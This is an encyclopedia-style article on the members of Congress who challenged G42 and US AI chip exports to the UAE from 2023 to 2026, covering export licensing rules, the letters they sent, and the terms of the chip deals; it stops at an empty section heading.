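# Members of Congress who challenged G42 and UAE AI chip deals, 2023–2026

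## G42, chip export licences and the powers of Congress

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). From 2023 to 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress questioned whether it should receive American investment and American AI chips. Some pointed to the company's reported ties to China. Others objected to the terms on which Washington agreed to export the chips, and Democrats also pressed the Trump administration over Emirati investment in a Trump family business. Most of these challenges were letters, because the Commerce Department approves chip exports and Congress has no vote on them.

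### Who owns and runs G42

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both G42 and MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi firm that invests in AI. Democrats later connected the chip decisions with President Trump's finances because of Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump and Witkoff families founded in 2024. Peng Xiao was G42's chief executive when members of Congress sent their first letters about the company.

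G42 is closely tied to the Emirati state, so a decision about the company is also a decision about the Emirati government. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), an issue brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes G42 as effectively under the UAE's control, with Microsoft as a minority shareholder. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) goes a little further, calling the company "state-run" and referring to its "royal owner".

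G42 sells AI applications and services, and it needs chips for the data centres its subsidiary Khazna builds. Training a large AI model, or running one for many users, takes thousands of specialised processors working in parallel, and two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the leading ones. Chavez estimates that a single one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi needs around 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Emirati leaders want more than a hosting business, and according to Just Security, they hoped that access to the best chips would let G42 train its own frontier models.

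### How a chip reaches the UAE

Until July 2026, companies needed an export licence from the US government to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted chip sales to China in 2022. In October 2023 it extended the controls to more chips and more countries, including the UAE. The requirement depended on where the chips were going, so Microsoft needed a licence to put chips in its own UAE facility, just as Nvidia needed one to sell to G42.

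BIS licence requirements also depend on where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 2023, a licence requirement has applied to companies headquartered in China, and to their subsidiaries, everywhere outside the United States, a BIS spokesperson said in a statement reported by Quartz (2026). A Chinese firm cannot lawfully avoid the requirement by taking delivery through a branch in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi.

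In outline, the exporter files an application with BIS that identifies the chips, the buyer and the intended use. BIS refers it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, each of which may recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through committees of more senior officials and can reach the president, under what the U.S. Code calls "referral, review, and escalation". An application can therefore stall for a long time without anyone refusing it. Licences for G42 moved slowly in 2025, and Just Security attributes the delay to worries at several agencies, including hints of concern from the State Department about the UAE having sensitive technology.

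Export licences usually come with conditions. Under the U.S. Code, the government can impose conditions on both American and foreign parties, and can later suspend or revoke a licence. When Washington approved chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE in September 2024, it restricted who could access them and for what purpose. For the much larger shipments under discussion in 2025, Chavez expected bans on Chinese technology and Chinese personnel at the sites, along with logging, audits and a right of inspection for US officials.

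These conditions are meant to prevent diversion, in which a controlled item, or the use of it, passes to someone not allowed to receive it. Use matters for data centres because a Chinese company that can rent time on a chip in Abu Dhabi over the internet has no need to smuggle it out, and an inspector who counts the chips in the building will find them all in place. BIS did not act against this until November 2026, when it issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' leasing of Nvidia computing power in third countries, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

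The Entity List restricts exports to specific organisations rather than whole countries. Once BIS adds a foreign company, university or agency to the list, nobody may send it controlled US goods without a licence. For some listed companies, the restriction also covers goods from outside the United States. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, written for clients by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that a foreign chip foundry using American technology needs a BIS licence to supply these companies. Listing G42 would have threatened its supply of controlled American technology wherever it operated, so even the suggestion carried weight when it came up in Congress in 2024.

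In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers with different levels of access. The rule limited access for the UAE, among other countries. In May 2025, just before the president's trip to the Gulf, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. Advanced chip exports to the UAE still required licences because the 2023 requirement stayed in force.

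Four decisions, all of which Chavez or Just Security describe, form the background to the members' letters:

- **April 2024.** Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on its board.
- **May 2025.** During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced an AI partnership and Stargate UAE, the first one-gigawatt part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, with OpenAI as its main tenant.
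- **November 2025.** The Commerce Department approved the first large licences for G42 itself, alongside others for the Saudi company Humain.
- **July 2026.** Commerce moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a group of mostly close US allies that receive the most favourable export treatment, and lifted the licence requirement for AI chips.

### What a member of Congress can do

Congress wrote the export control law, but the executive branch administers it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before amending the export regulations, and to explain the reasons for the change. The notice provision does not require the committees' consent. The Act also exempts most export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on public comment and judicial review. A member who opposes a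 licence, or a rule that makes licences unnecessary, therefore has to challenge it by other means.

The most common tool is a letter, which any member can send, alone or with colleagues, to a cabinet secretary or a chief executive. Members can use it to ask questions, demand documents and set a deadline. A letter by itself is not legally binding, but it lets members put an accusation on the public record and warn a company that a deal will attract attention.

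Committees hold hearings, but in practice their chairs control them, choosing the subject and most of the witnesses. Witnesses have to answer in public, and a false answer can be a crime. Many come voluntarily, partly because they know a chair can move to compel them. In November 2026, as members demanded investigations of Nvidia, three House chairmen secured private interviews with Jensen Huang, the company's former chief executive, and Tim Teter, its general counsel. The chairmen were Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs, Rick Crawford of Intelligence and John Moolenaar of the China Select Committee, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Huang and Teter agreed voluntarily, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026).

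A subpoena legally requires a person to testify or hand over documents, and someone who defies it risks being held in contempt. Committees issue subpoenas through the chair or by majority vote, so the power normally lies with the majority party. Republicans held the House throughout 2023–2026, and Democrats held the Senate until January 2025, when Republicans took control. Democrats who objected to the Trump administration's dealings with the UAE therefore could not issue committee subpoenas in either chamber without Republican support.

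A simple resolution records the opinion of one chamber and has no legal force outside it. A joint resolution becomes law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. Congress has a standing procedure for blocking foreign arms sales by joint resolution, but it had no such procedure for AI chips.

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2, with one member voting present, to advance Mast's AI Overwatch Act. The bill would give Congress a new power to block exports of AI chips to adversaries, similar to its power over arms sales, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) and The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026). The vote shows broad unease about chip exports in both parties. But a committee vote leaves a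 bill well short of law, and this one would not clearly cover sales to the UAE, which Washington treats as a partner.

### The right to see licence files

One provision of the export control law can give a letter from a member of Congress real force. Licence applications contain commercial information, and the government must withhold them from the public unless the commerce secretary decides that release is in the national interest. But under section 4820(h) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the government "shall" make any information it has obtained under the export regulations, including licence applications, available to a committee or subcommittee of appropriate jurisdiction "upon the request of the chairman or ranking minority member".

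The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party on a committee, so the provision gives the minority a rare power to demand documents without a majority vote. Ordinary members cannot use it, and some committee leaders may not be able to either, because the committee must have "appropriate jurisdiction". Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, which receive the notices of rule changes, plainly qualify. It is less clear whether the China Select Committee does, because the House set it up to investigate and recommend, without authority over legislation.

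Neither a committee nor its members may disclose information that a company submitted in confidence "unless the full committee determines" that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". A ranking member can therefore read the files but needs votes from the other party to publish them. The provision also sets no deadline for the department to answer a request and no penalty for ignoring one.

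Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the ranking member of Senate Banking, invoked this statutory power on 23 July 2026 in a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS. The letter came nine days after the rule that relaxed controls on the UAE, but it concerned China. Warren asked for records on a gap that she said the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had opened. A companion rule of January 2025 required chip foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC to presume that an advanced chip needs an export licence unless they have checked the customer. Warren argued that this presumption depended on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, and that the foundries had little to comply with once the administration stopped enforcing that requirement. She feared that Huawei could again use a front company to order chips from TSMC, possibly by the million, according to the Senate Banking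 Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

Mast published licence data on Nvidia and AMD chips for China on 19 November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called the release the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. Companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approvals covered December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. It was not clear how many of the chips reached China.

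The announcement presents the disclosure as an exercise of the chairman's own authority. Mast could have obtained the files alone, but by law he needed the full committee's authority to publish their confidential parts. Inquisitr reports that committee members voted that day to make the documents public.

The data drew criticism from both parties. Mast accused Nvidia of naming suspected smuggling fronts in its applications. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that strict conditions and limited volumes applied, while BIS cited consultation among several agencies. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. If that is right, an exporter's own assessment is of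 little use in reviewing licence applications for any destination, including the UAE.

Warren and Mast both used the provision on China, but its wording does not limit it to one country. The leaders of the same two committees could ask for the applications for G42's November 2025 licences and the conditions BIS attached. They would find less on anything G42 bought after July 2026, because a sale that needs no licence produces no application.

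## G42's ties to China: the letters of 2024 and early 2025

Members of Congress worried about the UAE's ties to China before any of them wrote about G42. In March 2022 Congress ordered the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, to report on the two countries' cooperation in defence, security and technology. It also asked the office to re-examine its earlier assurances that the UAE could protect American military technology, according to Roll Call's *China-UAE ties raise US technology safety questions for lawmakers* (2022).

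Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat who later became ranking member of the China Select Committee, was one supporter of the requirement. He pushed for it after the Wall Street Journal reported in late 2021 that US officials suspected China was secretly building a military base at Abu Dhabi's Khalifa port. Emirati officials told the newspaper they had no agreement or intention to host a Chinese base.

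In spring 2023 the agencies had still not formally reported, according to Roll Call's *Briefings on UAE-China ties revive lawmakers' worry about Mideast ally*. Krishnamoorthi said classified briefings had "only increased my concerns" about Chinese Communist Party influence in the UAE, and warned about Huawei equipment in Emirati telecoms. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wanted to keep a sale of F-35 jets and Reaper drones to the UAE on hold because of the country's links with Chinese security services. Neither man mentioned G42, but members of Congress soon made much the same argument about AI chips.

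### The press reports of November 2023

On 27 November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden officials had pushed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies. *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023) adds that the CIA had issued a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner* reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was among the officials who had raised the matter with the Emiratis, and that the possibility of sanctions had come up. Raimondo therefore knew about the problem well before Congress wrote to her.

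The same week, The Wire China, a business magazine, published its own investigation, based largely on corporate records. It found two G42 subsidiaries in China, both run by a former executive of Yitu, an AI company that the US government had sanctioned over the surveillance of Uyghurs. It also reported that the 42X Fund, a $10 billion G42 investment vehicle, had bought a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2023.

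Xiao responded within days, telling the Financial Times in early December that G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware and wind down relationships with other Chinese partners that might pose security risks. "We cannot work with both sides," he said (quoted in Confino, 2023). G42 made this promise about a month before the first congressional letter, so the letters did not prompt it.

### Gallagher's letter to the Commerce Department

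Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the China Select Committee, wrote to Raimondo on 3 January 2024. He asked her to examine whether G42 and 13 named subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. If she decided that any of them did not, he asked her to explain why by 2 February. The letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024) relies partly on press reports and partly on documents that the committee had reviewed but did not attach.

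**Xiao's company network.** Gallagher's broadest charge was that Xiao ran or was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that "materially support" Chinese military development and human rights abuses. He cited committee documents, which the letter does not describe. Outsiders can check part of the network because The Wire China had already named seven of the 13 affiliates. Its findings establish business links and, in some cases, who ran the companies, but not that the companies helped the Chinese military. The letter also says that G42 works extensively with China's military and intelligence services, but it identifies no contract with either.

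Five of the 13 names are Chinese or Hong Kong units of DarkMatter, an Emirati surveillance company. Xiao had run a DarkMatter subsidiary called Pegasus, and Gallagher, citing The Wire China, wrote that Pegasus had opened a Beijing branch with Xiao as executive director. Gallagher also called DarkMatter a corporate affiliate of G42 and noted that the State Department had fined some of DarkMatter's former American employees for breaking arms export law. DarkMatter's record is serious, but the best-known accusation is that the Emirati government used its tools to spy on opponents, which is evidence of misuse by the UAE and little evidence of whether technology reached China.

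**Huawei and BGI.** Gallagher's letter said that G42 had active relationships with Huawei and BGI, a Chinese genomics group, citing the New York Times, the Associated Press, CNN and Reuters. Huawei supplied G42's data centres, and G42 announced a joint Covid testing laboratory with BGI in 2020. BIS put several BGI units on the Entity List in March 2023 because of the risk that their genetic data would aid Chinese state surveillance.

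Gallagher then predicted that G42 would give BGI the computing capacity to exploit data from Americans, including "millions of pregnant women". He offered no evidence that G42 had done so. The headline of the Reuters article he cited mentions "millions of women" but not their nationality.

G42 signed a research partnership in June 2023 with Petuum, an American AI company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University. Petuum's founder, Eric Xing, and Xiao both held leadership positions at an AI university in Abu Dhabi that has ties to Chinese universities subject to US export controls. Gallagher asked BIS to investigate whether these connections helped "illicit technology transfer".

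He also raised the case of Song-Chun Zhu, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who returned to China and set up a state-backed AI institute. Gallagher cited Newsweek and a Georgetown University report on Zhu's career. He used committee documents to connect Zhu with Xing, whom Zhu had known for decades, and with joint research at a G42 subsidiary. The letter says that Zhu worked on Pentagon-funded research while taking part in a Chinese talent programme. The public summary from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), says that a Chinese scientist "stole" military-funded research from UCLA, but the letter does not accuse Zhu of theft.

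Gallagher's argument about American companies is closest to the later dispute over chips. Microsoft, Dell and other companies that develop and sell export-controlled technology had extensive commercial relationships with G42, and he argued that their hardware and software might be diverted to G42's Chinese affiliates. He inferred this risk from G42's connections and cited no case of diversion.

Commerce did not put G42 on the Entity List. It is unclear whether Raimondo ever answered Gallagher in writing. His successor mentioned the January letter when he wrote to the White House in July, but did not mention a reply.

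### G42's denial and the move to Lunate

G42 responded publicly on 11 January in its *Statement on the New York Times article*, which also covers Gallagher's letter. The company "categorically" denied connections to the Chinese government and its "military industrial complex". It acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese companies and called them standard practice in the industry.

In its denial, G42 said its strategy since 2022 had been not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technology. That is hard to accept as written, because its fund bought the ByteDance stake in 2023 and the company was still working to replace its Chinese hardware at the end of that year.

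By February 2024 G42 had announced that it was selling its stakes in Chinese companies. Gallagher said he was "glad to see" it reduce its exposure, and that any investment in China helps fund the Communist Party's military build-up and surveillance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). The committee later said that G42 had cut some Chinese ties after its inquiry. The share sale did follow the inquiry, but the Huawei promise came earlier, and the Biden administration had been pressing G42 for months.

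The sale looked less complete in July, when Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported that the Abu Dhabi firm Lunate had taken over management of the 42X Fund. The fund held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also oversees Lunate. According to Bloomberg, Lunate belonged to a conglomerate whose majority owner was Royal Group, Tahnoon's private investment firm and G42's parent company.

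It is unclear whether this transfer broke G42's promise to divest from China, which was part of a secret deal with the Biden administration whose terms have not been published. Bloomberg could not establish exactly what G42 had agreed to do with its Chinese assets. The transfer may have complied if the aim was to get Chinese shares off G42's own books, but it achieved very little if the aim was to separate G42's owner from Chinese technology companies. A G42 spokesman referred questions to the fund, which did not respond, and Lunate declined to comment. *American National Security FOR SALE*, a 2026 report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats, says the reporting suggests an attempt to "obfuscate" the company's ties to Beijing.

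### The Microsoft deal and the letter to Sullivan

Microsoft announced its investment in G42 on 15 April 2024. Under the deal, G42 would run its AI applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The Biden administration held up the investment until G42 made concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei equipment from its networks, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

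In the first of the deal's two phases, Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42. The second would involve exporting controlled chips and model weights, the numerical values an AI model learns in training. Weights matter for export control because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission.

Administration officials defended the deal as a way to pull the UAE away from China. Raimondo said it was partly meant to bring the country out of China's "camp" (The Circuit, *Second Thoughts*, 2024). In June, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called it a "positive development" because Microsoft would replace Huawei (Lim, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, 2024). On this view, refusing G42 American technology would leave the market to Huawei. Some Pentagon officials doubted that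 G42 would fully separate from China.

Michael McCaul of Texas, the Republican chairman of House Foreign Affairs, and John Moolenaar of Michigan, who had replaced Gallagher, wrote to National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan on 10 July 2024. Their letter, also published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), was friendlier than Gallagher's. They supported the administration's work with Microsoft and described "numerous productive conversations" with the company. They did not ask Sullivan to stop the deal, but they set out what they wanted before it went further:

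- **An intelligence assessment.** The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, should examine G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military, and the risk that American technology would reach China. The committees wanted the results before any technology, services or research went to G42.
- **A briefing.** Officials should brief both committees on the intelligence and the planned safeguards before approving the second phase.
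- **Stronger safeguards.** The second phase needed "significantly more robust" protections than the first, and Congress should help to set the rules for exporting chips and model weights.

The council belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but the chairmen sent their request through Sullivan. Their one new piece of public evidence was the UAE president's visit to Beijing on 30 May, when he reportedly discussed cooperation in AI. They also made a more serious charge, without giving a source, that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to entities working to evade US sanctions and export controls.

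The respondents gave general replies, and none committed to the assessment. A National Security Council spokesperson told Bloomberg that the administration was in "regular dialogue" with members and that Sullivan looked forward to continuing it. Microsoft said it was working closely with the council and the Commerce Department, and that national security would remain a priority. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, cited "substantial progress" on securing critical technologies.

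No formal answer or assessment appears to have become public. When Senate Banking Democrats described G42's Chinese ties in 2026, they relied on newspaper reports. The administration may have briefed the committees privately, since the chairmen had asked for a classified session. The administration approved chips for the Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE before the end of 2024.

### The cancelled staff meetings

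Relations with the China Select Committee worsened within days of the letter. Staff from both parties had planned to meet G42 and Emirati officials during a visit to the region on 16–19 July to discuss chip transfers and competition with China. A committee spokesperson told Reuters that Otaiba had "personally intervened" to stop the meetings, citing the letter to Sullivan. The spokesperson said the refusal left the committee with "even more concerns" about the Microsoft deal.

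The UAE embassy blamed a "miscommunication" and said it had learned of the delegation only shortly before the planned arrival. It also said it had met many of the committee's members and staff in recent months. The embassy did not dispute that the meetings fell through. The committee's account comes from one unnamed official who had been briefed on the cancellations. Saudi officials did meet the delegation, and the spokesperson described them as eager to address American concerns so that they could import advanced chips.

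### Red lines for the chip export rule

Only Republicans had signed the two earlier letters, but Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, joined Moolenaar in writing to Raimondo on 2 January 2025, as the Commerce Department was finishing the AI Diffusion Rule. They supported the rule and asked for two red lines, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025). The first would deny advanced American AI chips to any country that housed a Chinese military base or regularly hosted Chinese forces or intelligence capabilities. The second would restrict access to the weights of powerful closed models for any country that hosted Huawei cloud infrastructure.

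The committee's summary names neither G42 nor the UAE, but the first test recalls the dispute over Khalifa port. In 2023, the Washington Post reported leaked intelligence indicating that construction there had resumed after the UAE promised to halt it. Under such a rule, the UAE's access to chips could have depended on what US intelligence concluded about the port.

The proposal also applied its test to the whole country instead of the company. G42 could remove every Huawei server it owned and still lose access to model weights if another Emirati business hosted Huawei's cloud. That would close the gap the Lunate transfer had exposed, where a Chinese connection moves from one Emirati company to another. It would also punish G42 for decisions it might not control. Commerce issued a rule later that month that capped the UAE's chips, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May.

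### The missile report and the risk of diversion

The most serious allegation about G42's past came after these letters, on 25 October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had obtained information in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two sources told the newspaper that the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. US officials believed the improvement would give Chinese pilots more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

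The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025) quotes G42 as rejecting the claims as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent". The report rests on unnamed sources, and FDD calls it unconfirmed, though FDD also urged the Trump administration to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Officials disagreed about whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would benefit, and the transfer may not have broken any law. Senate Banking Democrats describe the technology as American, but the press accounts attribute it to G42 without saying that it came from the United States. Its origin matters because US export controls apply mainly to American technology and goods made with it.

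If the account is accurate, the agencies already had this information when McCaul and Moolenaar asked for an assessment. It would also be stronger evidence than anything in Gallagher's letter, because it describes an actual transfer to a blacklisted company, while shared executives and investments show only that G42 had the opportunity to pass technology to China. But the missile report concerns software that reached Huawei by 2022, and neither it nor the three letters identifies an American AI chip that G42 diverted.

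G42 has since promised to drop Huawei, and it now depends on chips that Washington could cut off, so helping a Chinese partner would put most of its business at risk. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that a former CIA operative who had investigated G42's Chinese links later helped Abu Dhabi meet American security demands. In October 2025, a G42 spokesperson said in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* that "gold-standard" measures would keep its chips from being diverted to China.

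These are good reasons to expect that G42 would be more careful with the chips themselves, but they are less reassuring about customers who use the chips remotely. Xiao had acknowledged a similar problem in November 2023, when he said that G42 could protect the data it held but that once data or models reached its customers, "you don't have that type of control anymore".

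## The terms of the chip deals: objections from both parties

Before May 2025, members of Congress mostly argued about whether to trust G42 with American technology. After President Trump announced an agreement in Abu Dhabi that month, they also argued about its terms, especially the number of chips and the safeguards on them. Republicans who spoke up generally wanted to tighten the deal, while Democrats wanted to stop or rewrite it.

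### The May 2025 agreement and the first reactions

The announcements gave few details, so members relied on press reports. The most commonly cited figure was a cap of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the whole UAE. According to Just Security, G42 had sought 100,000 a year, which would have been a fifth of the total. The administration was considering a deal for more than a million chips overall, and it was unclear who could use them or for what, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*.

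Moolenaar called for verifiable guardrails. On 15 May his committee introduced the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would have the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips. The bill would also require chipmakers to report any diversion of their products.

Seven Democrats, including Krishnamoorthi and the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees, condemned the deal the next day. In *Trump's Middle East AI Giveaway*, Warner, Coons and colleagues (2025) warned that G42 would get top chips despite its "well-documented history of cooperation" with China. They also feared that the United States would come to depend on the Gulf for AI as it once had for oil.

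Supporters of the deal said that China would supply the Gulf if America did not. The seven called this false, because China made fewer chips in total than the deals offered, and its chips were worse. If they were right, the UAE had no good alternative supplier and Washington could have asked for much more in return. But the argument was strongest in 2025 and would weaken as Chinese production grew.

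On 19 May eight Democratic senators, including Warren and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging them to reconsider the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia (Senate Democrats, 2025). They cited the two countries' dealings with Huawei and joint exercises with the Chinese military, and asked for safeguards for human rights, which the 16 May statement had not mentioned. They also called the promised Gulf investment illusory and said the real benefits appeared to go to Trump personally, through Gulf purchases of his family's cryptocurrencies.

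The senators' economic objection was that American start-ups would wait longer for scarce chips. They named OpenAI as one of the companies already struggling to get enough. But OpenAI was to be the main tenant of Stargate UAE, so some of the chips sent to Abu Dhabi would have eased its own shortage. The objection is stronger for chips that G42 would own and use itself.

### Moolenaar's eight conditions

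Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick on 27 June 2025. His letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, applauded the administration and said the UAE deal could "reinforce U.S. technology dominance" with appropriate guardrails. He then recommended eight measures for this deal and others like it:

1. Use access to American AI to win investment in the United States and help in replacing Chinese suppliers.
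2. Require advanced chips to report their location to the level of a city or state, as the Chip Security Act proposed.
3. Let no large American cloud company place more than 49% of its advanced computing power overseas, and let no single country without a US defence treaty host more than 10% of the world's computing power for training frontier models.
4. Set export limits in computing power instead of numbers of chips.
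5. Ban Chinese chips and equipment from the data centres, and bar Chinese entities and nationals from entering them or using them remotely.
6. Enforce strict cyber, physical and personnel security.
7. Train all frontier models in the United States and keep their weights under American control.
8. Make partners "choose sides" by refusing Chinese military bases, matching US export controls and restricting investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors.

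The fourth condition matters because chips differ in computing power. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, equates one Nvidia GB200 chip with about 2.5 of the older H100s. If the UAE filled its reported yearly quota of 500,000 chips with GB200s, it would receive the computing power of 1.25 million H100s. A limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents would have allowed only 200,000 GB200s.

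The difference also matters for G42's share. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres. At 100,000 chips a year, G42 would receive 200,000 H100-equivalents in that time if the chips were H100s, and 500,000 if they were GB200s. A cap that looked cautious when officials negotiated it could therefore let G42 pass the threshold after one change of chip generation.

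Some of the other conditions are less consistent with each other. The seventh would keep all frontier training in the United States, but the third would let a country such as the UAE host up to a tenth of the computing power used for it. The seventh also conflicted with the UAE's hope that G42 would train its own frontier models.

The eighth condition, which went furthest beyond chips, called for investment limits on the UAE's sovereign funds and private investors. Moolenaar named the former G42 China fund that Lunate had taken over. The limits would have closed off the transfer that undercut G42's divestment in 2024. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied.

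### The licences of November 2025

The first approvals under the agreement left G42 out. In October 2025 the administration cleared chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States in return, according to Semafor. G42's applications were still under negotiation with the Commerce Department, and Sheikh Tahnoon travelled to Washington repeatedly that year to press for chips.

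On 19 November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Just Security estimates that this would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, a tenth of the one gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE. By that measure, a gigawatt would need about 350,000 chips, far more than the 100,000 that Chavez estimated. At the GB200's ratio to the H100, G42's allowance equals about 87,500 H100s, well short of the frontier-scale threshold.

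The Commerce Department attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them in detail. G42 said it would run the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance framework it said was approved under the department's guidelines. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that G42 would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

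The next day, Krishnamoorthi called the approvals "an extraordinary national security mistake" and demanded an immediate briefing. He said the administration had acted "without guardrails or meaningful concessions". "Without guardrails" is too strong, because the licences did have conditions. But the public could not judge how strict those conditions were, and a briefing would have been the obvious way for a member to find out. Only a first batch of the chips had reached G42 by the following July, when the administration replaced licences for the company with a much looser arrangement.

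### What the July 2026 rule allows

The rule took effect on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removes the UAE from two groups of countries that face tighter controls, one for chemical and biological items and one for missile technology, and adds it to Country Group A:5. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

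BIS treats chips separately. It had been enforcing its chip licence requirement only for certain groups of countries, with an exemption for group A:5, so the UAE's upgrade to that group would by itself have freed every Emirati buyer from the requirement. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes this system as "entity-specific". Some recipients can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that covers many other sensitive goods, including some military items.

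| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
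| Other companies | Only if approved | Only if approved | Must apply to BIS |

The exemption applies only when the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, so G42 cannot use it to pass chips to an unlisted Emirati company. But the rule does not limit the number or total computing power of the chips G42 may buy. Just Security points out that the exemption also ends the security conditions on future purchases, including limits on Chinese customers' remote access, because those conditions were part of the licences.

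MGX, the investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, is not on the list. BIS said it intended to review licence applications involving MGX favourably.

G42's place on the list is temporary, and G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their approval if they have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security. That would be a large change for a company that the Emirati state effectively controls. The rule does not define a US company or specify whether majority American ownership would be enough.

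BIS can also extend the approval past the deadline by issuing a notice, and G42 can apply to stay on the list even if its ownership does not change. The commerce secretary would decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary export licences, have no stated role.

### The case for the deals

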